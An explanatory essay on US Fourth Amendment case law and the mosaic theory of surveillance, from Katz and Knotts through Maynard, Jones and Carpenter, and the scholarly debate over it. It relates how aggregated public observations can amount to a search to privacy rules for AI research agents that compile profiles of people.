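# When Public Facts Add Up to a Search: US Surveillance Case Law and Rules for AI Research Agents

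## What is a "search", and why did public information fall outside it?

In United States constitutional law, a search is a government act that the Fourth Amendment regulates. Officers generally need a warrant for one when they are looking for evidence of a crime. For decades courts held that officers who merely observe what anyone could see have not searched. Under the mosaic theory, however, a series of government acts can together be a search although no single act is one. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in *United States v. Maynard* that four weeks of satellite tracking of one car on public roads was a search, and judges have argued about the theory ever since. The newest landmark is the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Chatrie v. United States*, on police access to phone location records. The argument now matters outside policing too, because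 AI systems can collect and combine public facts about a person on request.

### What the amendment covers

The Fourth Amendment, in force since 1791, has two clauses. The first protects people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". The second sets the conditions for a warrant, a judge's or magistrate's written permission to search or seize. Officers must swear to facts that show probable cause, which is roughly a good reason to believe they will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must also specify the place they will search and the people or things they will seize.

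Only government can violate the Fourth Amendment, a limit the Supreme Court applied strictly in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). McDowell ran an energy company's natural gas division until he was dismissed for alleged fraud. Company men and private detectives then occupied his Pittsburgh office. Someone blew open two safes and forced his desk, and the company took his private papers. It later gave some of them to the Department of Justice for a grand jury. The Court let prosecutors keep the papers because no federal official had taken part in the theft or known of it until months afterwards. McDowell could still seek redress from the people who had robbed him. By the same logic, a newspaper, data broker or AI company that compiles a file on someone for its own purposes is outside the Fourth Amendment, though other laws may apply to it.

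Whether police conduct counts as a "search" can affect whether officers need a warrant and whether their evidence can be used at trial. The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, as the Supreme Court restated in *Chatrie*, but a search for evidence of crime is generally unreasonable without a warrant that meets the requirements of probable cause and particularity. If officers search unlawfully, a court may suppress what they found, keeping it out of the trial. That remedy goes back to *Weeks v. United States* (1914), where, according to FindLaw, the Court held that the warrantless seizure of a defendant's letters violated his rights. Suppression has exceptions, and the trial judge in *Chatrie* applied one. He thought the warrant for the phone data plainly violated the amendment but admitted the data because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

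If an act is neither a search nor a seizure, the Fourth Amendment allows officers to do it to anyone, with or without a good reason, and without ever involving a judge.

### From trespass to expectations of privacy

In the early twentieth century, the Court tied searches to physical intrusion. It held in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) that tapping a telephone line was not a search if the agents had not trespassed. In *Goldman v. United States* (1942), it applied the same rule to agents who listened to a man in his office through a device on the wall of the next room.

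The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a recorder to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles and caught Katz passing gambling information to Miami and Boston. The appeals court found no violation because nothing had entered the booth. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the amendment "protects people, not places". The government argued that anyone could see Katz through the glass parts of the booth. The justices replied that he had shut the door to keep out "the uninvited ear", and that his words were still private even though he was visible.

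The agents in *Katz* had been careful. They made six recordings of about three minutes each, turned the recorder on only when they expected Katz to be calling, and did not listen on the one occasion when they picked up somebody else. The Supreme Court accepted all of this and said that a magistrate could have approved the plan in advance. It still overturned the conviction because the agents had set their own limits without independent review.

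Later courts adopted the test in Justice John Harlan's concurring opinion. Under that test, the government conducts a search when it invades an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and that society is prepared to recognize as reasonable. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the amendment's words describe tangible things, which a conversation is not, and that judges have no business rewriting the text to suit the times. The test is still disputed. In *Chatrie*, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued for a return to property rights as the sole measure of a search, and the majority answered that the Court had applied *Katz* for some 60 years. *United States v. Jones* (2012) had already restored physical trespass as an additional way to show a search.

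### What anyone could see

In *Katz*, the Supreme Court broadened the Fourth Amendment's protection and, in the same passage, limited it. The Court wrote that "what a person knowingly exposes to the public" gets no protection, even if the exposure happens at home, but that what a person tries to keep private may be protected, even in a place open to everyone. Under this rule, the amendment covered what Katz said in the phone booth but not a car on the highway.

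The leading case on cars is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Minnesota officers suspected a man of buying chemicals to make drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper, a battery-powered radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform and then followed the drum by eye and by radio. A second man drove it into Wisconsin and began trying to evade them. The officers gave up visual pursuit and lost the signal. About an hour later, they picked up the signal again with a monitor in a helicopter, near a secluded cabin that Knotts occupied. After three days of intermittent watching, they obtained a warrant for the cabin and found a drug laboratory.

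The Court held that following the beeper was not a search. A driver on public roads "voluntarily conveyed to anyone who wanted to look" his direction, stops and destination, so he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. The officers had lost sight of the car, but the Court found it enough that a police car could have followed it the whole way and seen it arrive. "We have never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality," Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority. The test therefore compared the beeper with an imaginary pursuer who never tires or loses the trail, and did not account for the beeper's low cost.

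*Knotts* had two limits. The officers had not used the beeper to learn what happened inside the cabin, where the ordinary protection of a home still applied. The defendant also warned that the government's position would permit round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen, and the Supreme Court replied that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever arose, it could decide then whether different principles applied. *Maynard* relied on that open question twenty-seven years later.

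### What a person tells a company

A different rule, the third-party doctrine, covered information held in a business's files rather than in public view. It holds that a person keeps no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else.

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976) applied the doctrine to bank records. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery used grand jury subpoenas to obtain Mitch Miller's checks, deposit slips and statements from two banks. The banks did not tell him, an omission the Court called "without legal consequences here, however unattractive it may be". The Court reasoned that the records belonged to the banks, and that a depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass on his information, even if he shared it for a limited purpose and trusted the bank to keep it confidential.

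Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court considered dialed telephone numbers. A woman in Baltimore had been getting threatening calls from a man who said he had robbed her. Police traced the license plate of a suspicious car to Michael Lee Smith and, without a warrant, asked the telephone company to install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialed from a line but not the conversation. The next day it showed a call from Smith's home to the victim. The Court held that this was not a search either. It reasoned that callers know they must give the company a number to complete a call, and that the switching equipment was only the modern form of the human operator.

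The dissents in *Smith* resemble early versions of the mosaic theory. Justice Potter Stewart observed that most people are content to have their own number in the directory, but hardly anyone would want the world to see a list of every number they had called, because it could expose the most intimate details of their life. Justice Thurgood Marshall attacked the doctrine's premise, writing that "Privacy is not a discrete commodity, possessed absolutely or not at all." He argued that people who give a phone company information for billing have not given it to the police, and that they have not really chosen to take a risk if the only alternative is to do without a telephone. The Court has since accepted part of this argument for phone location records, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and again in *Chatrie*, but has left *Miller* and *Smith* in place for the kinds of records they concerned.

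### One step at a time

Both rules depend on what Orin Kerr, a law professor and the best-known critic of the mosaic theory, called the sequential approach. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr 2012) describes courts as examining each thing the officers did and asking whether that act, by itself, was a search. If an officer puts a key in a lock and then opens the door, the court considers each act separately. It does the same if an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down. The question in much of the case law is then whether the government moved from outside a private space to inside it. According to Kerr, courts take this approach throughout Fourth Amendment law, including when they decide whether a search was reasonable and what remedy the defendant should have.

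Suppose an officer standing on public streets notes the same car thirty times in a month. Seeing a car in traffic is not a search under *Knotts*, so each sighting is lawful without a warrant, the thirtieth as much as the first. Suppose also that eight of the sightings were outside the same cancer clinic, always on a Tuesday or Friday morning. Whoever holds the list has probably learned that somebody in that car is ill, which they could not have learned from any single entry. Under the sequential approach, a court would judge each sighting separately and would not consider what the full list reveals.

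That is a real gap, but critics sometimes overlook a practical advantage of the method. An officer can tell before acting whether the next step needs a warrant, without knowing what colleagues saw last week.

### Where the word "mosaic" came from

Kerr called the new approach the "mosaic theory" in a blog post on August 6, 2010, the day the D.C. Circuit decided *Maynard*. The metaphor was older and came from the government's own arguments in court.

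The D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) is an early example. Twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's (NSA) alleged warrantless interception of their international messages. The government refused to confirm or deny that it had intercepted any of them. The plaintiffs said a bare yes or no could hardly harm national security, but the judges found this naive. They reasoned that a foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs could compare whose messages the NSA had caught with whose it had missed, and infer which communication circuits it was monitoring. The court wrote that intelligence gathering had become more like "the construction of a mosaic" than cloak-and-dagger work, and it quoted a 1972 decision of another appeals court: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great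 moment" to someone with a broad view of the scene. The plaintiffs lost, so the argument that small details can add up protected the alleged surveillance program from their challenge.

The same reasoning spread to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Agencies argued that they should withhold harmless-looking documents because an adversary could piece them together, and according to Just Security, the government made this argument more often after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Department of Justice also reported a FOIA ruling that extended the reasoning beyond espionage to medical privacy, on the theory that learning of one prescription "could be the missing link" for someone who already knew fragments of a patient's health information.

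No one seriously disputes that pieces of information of little use alone can gain significance in combination. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, called this a basic precept of intelligence gathering. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, agreed that the factual claim is uncontroversial and noted that people usually offer it as an argument for something. In secrecy cases it supported telling the public less, but the court in *Maynard* used it to support limiting what the police may gather. The judges openly invoked the government's own "mosaic theory" and repeated the line about the trivial and the momentous, in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*.

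### Research agents and behavioral specifications

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs its own queries, reads the results and combines them into an answer. The user is the person or organization that gives it the task, and the subject is the person it gathers information about. A behavioral specification is a written statement of what an AI system should do, precise enough to train or test against. "Respect privacy" is too vague to qualify, but an instruction to leave a private individual's home address out of any answer about their daily routine comes closer, because a tester can check whether the agent complied.

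A research agent can read hundreds of public pages about one person, such as a property record, a race result, a parish newsletter and a caption under someone else's photo. Each page is about as harmless as one sighting of a car. A specification that applies to each page separately will let the agent read and use them all, for the same reason that the sequential approach permits thirty sightings. The user may still learn something about the person from the finished profile that none of the pages disclosed.

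## How did courts come to hold that public observations can add up to a search?

Courts reached this position through three decisions in eight years. The D.C. Circuit adopted the idea in *Maynard* in 2010. Two years later, five Supreme Court justices supported some version of it in separate opinions, although the Court decided that case on another ground. In 2018 a majority of the Supreme Court relied on those opinions to protect a week of phone location records. The judges gave different reasons, which do not always lead to the same result.

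### *Maynard*: a month on public roads

*United States v. Maynard* (D.C. Circuit, 2010) was a joint appeal by Antoine Jones, who owned a Washington nightclub called Levels, and Lawrence Maynard, who managed it. A task force of FBI agents and city police suspected them of dealing cocaine. Investigators watched the club, aimed a camera at its front door and tapped Jones's phone. In 2005 they also obtained a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep he drove. The warrant was valid for ten days and only in the District of Columbia, but agents attached the tracker on the eleventh day, in Maryland. The government therefore later had to argue that it had not needed a warrant.

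For 28 days, the tracker recorded the Jeep's location to within 50 to 100 feet and sent more than 2,000 pages of data to a government computer, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Jones* (2012), the later ruling in the same case. The data connected Jones to a house in Maryland where police had found $850,000 in cash and 97 kilograms of cocaine. After one jury could not agree on the conspiracy charge, a second jury convicted both men, and the judge sentenced Jones to life in prison.

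On August 6, 2010, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously reversed Jones's conviction. Maynard lost his appeal because only Jones had challenged the tracking. The court called the GPS data essential to the prosecution, which had no evidence that Jones ever possessed drugs or took part in a particular sale.

Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, first had to deal with *Knotts*, the beeper case. The government argued that *Knotts* had left open only the question of mass surveillance, since the justices had used the word "dragnet". Ginsburg answered that they had used it in reply to the defendant's warning about round-the-clock surveillance. In his view, *Knotts* covered a single journey and did not settle whether tracking one person for weeks was a search. Two other federal appeals courts had already approved prolonged GPS tracking under *Knotts*, but the defendants in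 those cases had not argued that it left this question open.

The court then had to apply *Katz* and decide whether Jones had exposed a month of his movements to the public. Ginsburg gave two separate arguments that he had not.

### No stranger would see it all

The first argument concerns what the court called actual exposure. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person has no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they knowingly expose to the public.
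2. Whether a person has exposed something depends on what they can reasonably expect others to do. It is not enough that somebody could lawfully do it.
3. The chance that a stranger would observe all of one person's movements for a month is "essentially nil".
4. Jones therefore had not exposed the whole of his month's movements, even though he had exposed each trip.

The second premise matters most because the government argued that officers could lawfully have followed the Jeep everywhere. Ginsburg relied on *Bond v. United States* (2000), in which a Border Patrol agent squeezed a bus passenger's soft bag in the overhead rack and felt a brick of methamphetamine. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because passengers expect others to move their bags but not to feel them for their contents. He also relied on *Florida v. Riley* (1989), in which police looked into a greenhouse from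 a helicopter. Five justices thought it mattered how often other people actually flew over at that height.

These precedents support the premise less firmly than Ginsburg suggested. When the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, it cited *California v. Greenwood* (1988), in which the justices let police go through trash bags left at the curb even though the owners thought it unlikely that anyone would look inside. The justices in *Knotts* also had not considered how likely anyone was to follow a car for 100 miles. The department also cited *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which agents used a beeper to follow a can of ether over five months. The Court objected to signals that revealed the inside of private places but expressed no concern about the length of the tracking.

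### The whole reveals something new

Ginsburg then considered a reply that the government had not made separately. Perhaps Jones had exposed the month's movements "constructively", because every trip that made up the month was in public view. The court rejected this too, and its reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Exposing each part of something amounts to exposing the whole only if the whole reveals no more than the parts do.
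2. A month of movements reveals facts that no single trip reveals.
3. Jones therefore had not exposed the whole by exposing each trip.

To support the second premise, Ginsburg explained that only long observation shows what a person does repeatedly, what they never do, and what they do in sequence. An observer learns little from one visit to a gynecologist, but would interpret it differently if the same person went to a baby supply store a few weeks later. Someone who knew all of a person's travels could work out whether that person was a weekly churchgoer, a heavy drinker, an unfaithful husband or a patient in treatment. Ginsburg said that knowing all of those travels differs in kind, not degree, from knowing about a single trip. The prosecution's own argument was an example, since it told the jury to look for "the pattern" in Jones's movements. In closing, it matched his phone calls to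 the GPS readings to show that he would tell a man at the drug house he was ten minutes away, and the Jeep would arrive soon afterwards.

The court relied on *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a case about the FBI's rap sheets, or summaries of a person's criminal record. The individual events were public, but the Supreme Court found a distinct privacy interest in the compiled summary and allowed the FBI to withhold it. Ginsburg also noted that the justices in *Smith v. Maryland* had considered whether callers expect the phone company to make a list of the numbers they dial. Neither case settled the matter, because *Reporters Committee* interpreted the Freedom of Information Act and the Court found no search in *Smith*.

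The two arguments can give different answers. If residents of a town filmed every street and posted the footage online, a stranger could easily observe somebody's whole month. The first argument would then weaken, although the footage would be just as revealing as a GPS log. The reverse can happen with a delivery van that drives the same route every day. Nobody would bother to watch it for a month, so the first argument still applies, but a month of watching might show little more than one day would.

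After finding that Jones had not exposed his movements over the month, the court still had to decide whether society accepted his expectation of privacy as reasonable. Ginsburg pointed to state laws as evidence that it did. California, for example, had restricted private use of electronic trackers and declared that secret tracking violates a person's reasonable expectation of privacy. He also cited rulings by the highest courts of New York and Washington State that required warrants for GPS tracking.

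The court did not decide whether it would be a search for human officers to watch someone for a month. Ginsburg doubted the question would come up often, because an extra day of GPS tracking costs almost nothing, while an extra day of following someone takes several officers. An agent in the case had testified that physical surveillance "is actually hard" and that suspects notice when they keep seeing the same vehicle.

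The full D.C. Circuit (2010) declined to rehear the case that November, with four judges dissenting. Chief Judge David Sentelle wrote that a driver's reasonable expectation of privacy on the highway was zero under *Knotts*, and that any number of zeros still adds up to zero. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later joined the Supreme Court, also wanted to hear Jones's simpler argument that the agents had physically intruded on his property when they attached the tracker. The three judges who first decided the appeal had not addressed that argument.

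### *Jones*: a trespass, and two other reasons

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously on January 23, 2012, that the government had conducted a search, but the justices split five to four over the reason. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Anthony Kennedy, Clarence Thomas and Sonia Sotomayor. He reasoned that a car is one of the "effects" the Fourth Amendment protects, and that the government had physically occupied it to obtain information, which people in 1791 would have regarded as a search. He also wrote that *Katz* had never removed this older protection, and that *Knotts* did not conflict with the ruling because officers there had hidden the beeper before Knotts received the drum.

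On this ground the justices did not need to decide whether Jones had exposed a month of travel to the public, and even an hour of tracking would have been a search. The holding is therefore of limited use for surveillance that requires no physical contact. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* makes this point, citing cell phones and GPS units already built into cars. Scalia said courts would judge such cases under *Katz*. He allowed that reproducing a month of visual surveillance electronically might be unconstitutional even without a trespass, but left the question for later.

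Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, agreed that there had been a search but thought the majority had focused on the wrong act. He argued that the serious intrusion was the long tracking, since attaching a small, light object to the underside of a car does almost no harm. He added that the trespass rule would give drivers no protection if the government persuaded manufacturers to build a tracker into every new car.

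Alito himself argued that, before the technology existed, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. To watch a car constantly for four weeks, police would have needed a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, an expense that only an unusually important investigation could justify. People therefore came to expect that police would not, and in most cases could not, secretly record every movement of their car for a very long time. GPS removed the expense, but Alito thought people could still hold the expectation. He concluded that short tracking on public streets was consistent with it and that longer tracking "in investigations of most offenses" was not. He did not say exactly when tracking became a search, but he wrote that it had done so before four weeks were up and that police who were unsure could ask for a warrant.

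This reasoning also explains why Alito left open the treatment of "extraordinary offenses". A standard based on what police would have done without GPS allows more surveillance of crimes for which they would have paid for it anyway. Scalia objected that no precedent made whether a search occurred depend on the crime under investigation. He asked why a large cocaine conspiracy was not extraordinary, and what the rule would be for tracking a suspected seller of stolen electronics for two days or a suspected terrorist for six months.

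Alito himself acknowledged another difficulty, which is that new technology can change how much privacy people expect, and they may come to accept its loss as inevitable. He therefore thought legislation might be the best solution, as it had been for wiretapping after *Katz*. But Congress and most states had passed no law on GPS tracking by police.

His argument did not depend on what the agents learned, so four weeks of tracking would have violated the same expectation even if the man had driven only to work and back.

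### Sotomayor on short tracking

Justice Sotomayor gave Scalia his fifth vote and also agreed with Alito about long tracking. She went further, arguing that even short GPS tracking raises concerns of its own because it produces a precise record from which the government can learn about a person's "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations". She quoted a New York court's list of trips that most people would consider private, including visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, a union meeting, a mosque and a gay bar, any one of which a tracker could record in an afternoon.

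Sotomayor also worried that people who know the government may be watching can become less willing to associate with others or say what they think. Ordinary surveillance is limited because police have few officers to spare and the public may object if it notices them. GPS tracking is cheap and secret, so it largely avoids both limits. The government can also store the records and consult them years later.

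She would therefore ask whether people reasonably expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will". She did not think this question was settled by the fact that officers could lawfully have obtained the same information by following the car. She would also ask whether police should have such a tool without outside oversight. She suggested reconsidering the third-party doctrine, which she thought poorly suited to a time when people disclose so much to companies during everyday tasks. She acknowledged that the case did not require answering these questions, since the trespass was enough to decide it.

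Kerr counted five justices in favor of some form of the mosaic theory: Sotomayor, Alito and the three justices who joined Alito's opinion. All five objected to four weeks of tracking in an ordinary case, but only Sotomayor gave a reason that could also apply to tracking for a single afternoon. According to Kerr, the FBI's general counsel told a law school audience soon afterwards that the opinions were causing significant turmoil inside the bureau. Meanwhile, one federal trial court had declined to apply the theory to phone location data, and a Montana judge had suggested applying it to cameras in public places.

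### *Carpenter*: the record in the phone company's files

In *Carpenter v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court could not rely on the trespass rule because no agent had touched anyone's property. The FBI was investigating a series of robberies and had identified the phone numbers of several suspects, including Timothy Carpenter. Prosecutors wanted his cell-site location information (CSLI), which is the phone carriers' record of which cell sites a phone connected to and when. They obtained it with court orders under the Stored Communications Act, which can be issued on less than the probable cause needed for a warrant. One order was for 152 days of records from MetroPCS, which produced 127 days. The other was for seven days from Sprint, which produced two, covering a period when the phone was roaming in Ohio. Altogether the government received 12,898 location points, an average of 101 a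 day.

On June 22, 2018, the Court held by five votes to four that the government had conducted a search and generally needed a warrant for such records. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (McCubbin, *Summary*, 2018). Each of the four had signed one of the two concurring opinions in *Jones*. Roberts cited both concurrences to support the view that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements, which made an idea that was not needed to decide *Jones* part of a majority's reasoning.

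The third-party doctrine also supported the government's position, since the records belonged to the carriers. The Court declined to extend *Miller* and *Smith* to CSLI, citing the records' "deeply revealing nature", their "depth, breadth, and comprehensive reach", and the "inescapable and automatic nature" of their collection.

The first factor is close to Sotomayor's concern. Roberts repeated her list of associations and described the records as an intimate window into a person's life.

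The opinion gives a fair idea of what depth, breadth and reach mean, though the Court did not define them one by one. A phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes, including into homes, doctors' offices and other private places that a car cannot enter. Carriers also keep records on all their customers for years, so police can reconstruct where somebody was on a past date even if nobody suspected that person at the time. A GPS tracker on a Jeep, by contrast, records only the movements made after an agent attaches it.

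The last factor is the most direct response to the third-party doctrine. Roberts thought carrying a phone is not a voluntary disclosure in the sense of *Miller* and *Smith*, because people "compulsively" keep their phones with them and the phones create location records without any deliberate act by the user.

The majority limited its ruling to historical CSLI. It did not rule on real-time location data or on tower dumps, in which police obtain a list of every device that connected to one cell site during a given period. It also said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. The ruling therefore left cameras on public streets, the nearest modern equivalent of the officer in *Knotts*, for later cases.

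In its third footnote, the Court also declined to say whether police could obtain CSLI for some shorter period without a search, or how long that period might be. The majority wrote that it was enough to hold that accessing seven days of CSLI is a search. The order to Sprint covered seven days, though it yielded only two days of records. The Court did not explain why a week should matter, so police know they need a warrant for seven days or more of CSLI, but not whether they need one for less.

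### Did the Court adopt the mosaic theory?

Lawyers disagree about whether *Carpenter* adopted the mosaic theory. The Court considered what months of location points reveal together, which looks like the mosaic theory. It did not ask whether obtaining a single point, which shows roughly where a phone was at one moment, was a search. But the majority refused to say how many points make a search, and some of its factors concern the kind of record and how companies collect it. According to Wilson's *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a 2021 student note in the *Texas Law Review Online*, Kerr reads the case as protecting certain kinds of records entirely, so that one location point receives the same protection as the whole database. On that reading, courts would not need to consider what the points reveal together.

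Taylor Wilson proposed a reading between these two, in which a court that follows *Carpenter* takes two steps. It first decides whether the kind of information at issue, once combined, could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. It then considers whether the amount police obtained in the particular case did so. The *Jones* concurrences, by contrast, treated the amount as one factor in a single inquiry into the facts of the case. Wilson's main evidence is the order of the argument in *Carpenter*, where Roberts described what phone location records can reveal before he discussed the length of time.

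The cases Wilson collected show how much the choice of reading can matter. In *People v. Edwards* (2019), a New York court held that obtaining two days of CSLI was not a search and compared it to "taking a single snapshot" of someone on the street. In *People v. Simpson* (2018), another New York court had held that obtaining three days of CSLI was a search, because it saw no important difference between three days and seven.

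Courts have also divided over real-time phone tracking. In *Sims v. State* (2019), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals accepted that such tracking could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy, but found that less than three hours of it did not. In *State v. Muhammad* (2019), Washington State's highest court held that obtaining real-time cell-site location information is always a search, finding "no rational point to draw the line" between a little tracking and too much.

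Wilson argued that his two-step reading would let courts draw clear lines by type of data, so police would know in advance when they need a warrant. The first step can do that, as *Muhammad* shows, but the second makes the answer uncertain again. After *Sims*, a Texas officer knows that three hours may be acceptable but not whether three days would be. Wilson suggested that the two steps might be a transition to a standard based only on the type of information. That would be a capability test, under which a court judges a surveillance method by what it can reveal, regardless of how much data police collected in the case. The Supreme Court took up the issue again in *Chatrie*.

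Few of these courts used the theory's name. Wilson found that only fifteen Fourth Amendment decisions between *Carpenter* and March 2021 contained the word "mosaic", although many more considered how long police watched someone or how much data they collected.

### Five tests in three cases

*Maynard*, *Jones* and *Carpenter* contain at least five distinct tests. No judge set them out as a list, and several opinions combine two or more of them.

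| Test | Question for the court | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Did the surveillance last too long? | Alito in *Jones*; the seven-day holding in *Carpenter* |
| Whole picture | Do the observations together reveal something that none reveals alone? | The second argument in *Maynard* |
| Past practical limits | Would police have been able and willing to do this without the technology? | Alito in *Jones* |
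| Sensitivity | Does the information expose matters such as beliefs, health or relationships? | Sotomayor in *Jones*; *Carpenter* |
| Reach of the record | How many people, places and past dates does the record cover, and could people avoid it? | *Carpenter* |

A rule based on the first test is a duration threshold, under which watching becomes a search only after a certain length of time or number of observations. Alito's test of past practical limits concerns the police. The first argument in *Maynard* is similar but concerns what a stranger would do.

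The tests give different answers for the officer who notes the same car thirty times in a month, eight of them outside a cancer clinic. Under the whole-picture test, the list may well count as a search, because the entries together suggest that someone in the car is ill. Under the sensitivity test, a judge might be troubled by even one visit to the clinic. Alito's historical test weighs against calling it a search, because an officer with a notebook could have made the same list a century ago. The record's small reach also weighs against it, since the list covers one car for one month and nothing from before the officer started. Length is harder to judge, because the thirty glimpses span a month but may amount to only a few minutes of watching.

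Now suppose the thirty entries come from plate readers, automated cameras that record the license plate, place and time of every passing vehicle. The police know the same things about this car. But the system has also recorded every other driver who passed, and an officer can look up earlier sightings of someone who was not a suspect at the time. The tests of reach and past practical limits therefore now favor the driver.

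## What are the main objections to judging observations together?

The five tests give different results even for one car seen thirty times, and Kerr made that kind of inconsistency central to his 2012 case against the mosaic theory. He agreed that courts may have to tighten their rules as surveillance gets cheaper, but he objected to doing so by adding acts together. That method raises many questions that don't come up when a court judges each act separately, and he thought courts could not readily answer them from the text and history of the Fourth Amendment. Other objections are that acts which are not searches cannot add up to one, and that police cannot obey a limit they discover only after passing it.

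### Four questions for a mosaic rule

Kerr asked what standard applies, which acts a court should group together, when a mosaic search is reasonable, and what remedy follows for an unreasonable one.

Besides choosing among the tests of Ginsburg, Alito and Sotomayor, a court must decide which stage counts as the search: collecting information, analyzing it or using it. Courts had traditionally regulated only the collecting. Yet Alito wrote of an expectation that police would not "secretly monitor and catalog" a person's movements, and cataloging comes after collection. Kerr asked what would happen if a private company gathered the data on its own and the government only analyzed it. If collecting the data is the search, the company did it, and the Fourth Amendment does not bind companies. If combining the data is the search, the government may have searched without collecting anything. *Carpenter*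 later settled part of this by treating the government's access to a carrier's records as the search, but it left open what happens when police collect data themselves and don't combine it for years.

The strangest examples come from deciding which observations to group together. Kerr assumed, for the sake of argument, that GPS tracking becomes a search after seven days. If police set a tracker to record a car's position for one hour a day and leave it on for 28 days, they have tracked the car for either 28 days or 28 hours, and the seven-day limit doesn't settle which. If state police track a suspect for five days and federal agents track the same suspect for another five soon afterwards, whether anyone conducted a search depends on whether the court adds the two investigations together. The user of an AI agent could exploit the same gap by splitting up a task. Adding up different methods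 is just as hard. Six days of GPS, three days of phone location and one day of watching by eye might count as ten days or as six.

If a mosaic search needs a warrant, the warrant must describe the place to be searched, but an officer who wants to follow someone for a month cannot know where that person will go. It is also unclear what the officer must have probable cause to believe. Kerr described a 2011 case in which federal investigators asked a magistrate judge in Maryland for a warrant to find a fugitive through GPS and phone data. They showed that the man was wanted and that the data would help find him, but the judge refused because they had not shown that his location was itself evidence of a crime.

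The remedy is uncertain too. Suppose police track a car for ten days under the seven-day limit and see the driver commit a crime on the second day. A court could suppress all ten days of data or only the last three. The police acted lawfully on the second day, and they would have had that evidence even if they had stopped after seven. It is also unclear who may challenge the tracking, since defendants can normally object only to violations of their own rights. Kerr cited *United States v. Luna-Santillanes* (2012), in which three people in a heroin business shared three cars. Investigators tracked one car for two months, another for a few days and the third for two days, so they watched the group for a long time but may not have watched each member for long.

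Kerr thought it significant that the theory's defenders had offered no answers. One group of scholars had written that working out such puzzles "is why we have judges".

### What judges did with the questions

Law professor Matthew Tokson replied to Kerr in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020) with a count of court decisions. He had coded about 550 decisions that cited *Carpenter*. In 139 of them, the court used the case to reach a new conclusion about a search. Of those 139 opinions, 71 weighed how much data the government had gathered, and none of the other 68 rejected doing so. After adding the few opinions that discussed the mosaic theory by name, he counted about 73 in its favor and 3 against. He wrote that few problems had appeared apart from deciding where to draw the line, which happens in almost every area of law.

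The count shows that judges are willing to weigh the amount, but not that they weigh it the same way. The New York courts that disagreed over two and three days of phone records both considered the amount, so a count like this would group them together.

Tokson also separated two versions of the theory. Under the weak form, the amount of one kind of information police obtained matters, so tracking a phone for forty years is worse than tracking it for two seconds. The strong form adds up everything the government knows about a person from any source. If officials already know that John sees a podiatrist and eats pretzels, looking at his utility records might be a search. Tokson would reject the strong form, for Kerr's reasons, and keep the weak one.

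This compromise removes the need to add GPS days to phone days, but it doesn't settle how to treat a tracker that records for one hour a day. It also leaves a lot uncovered. A research agent could build a profile from a property record, a race result and a parish newsletter, and only the strong form would cover a profile that combines so many kinds of sources.

Kerr had also called the mosaic theory a dramatic departure from existing law. Gregory Brazeal, in *Mass Seizure and Mass Search* (2020), answered that courts have long judged acts in aggregate when they decide whether police have seized a person. Both writers relied on *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court's case on stopping and frisking people in the street. Kerr noted that the Court examined the watching, the stopping and the frisking as separate acts. Brazeal emphasized that, after *Terry*, police need probable cause for an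 arrest but only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard, for a brief stop. He proposed two levels of protection for digital searches too, with reasonable suspicion for the less invasive ones and a warrant for the rest. That would partly answer when a mosaic search is reasonable, but courts would have to draw two lines instead of one.

### Kerr's alternative

Kerr argued that courts could deal with new technology without judging observations together. In *Katz*, his model, the justices treated the recording of a phone booth as a search from the start, whatever its length. Courts could likewise set one rule for GPS tracking of any length. If they thought the technology had not changed much, they could keep *Knotts* and leave tracking to legislatures. If they thought it had greatly increased police power, they could overturn *Knotts* and make all such tracking a search. Kerr called restoring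 an older balance between police and public "equilibrium-adjustment". He saw the mosaic theory as an attempt to do this through an "awkward halfway measure".

He also feared that the theory would discourage legislatures from acting. Congress passed a financial privacy law in 1978 in response to *Miller* and a law on pen registers in 1986 in response to *Smith*. By contrast, several bills on GPS tracking seemed to stall after *Jones*, although Kerr admitted this was sparse evidence. Relying on legislatures can also mean a long wait, as the pen register law came seven years after *Smith*.

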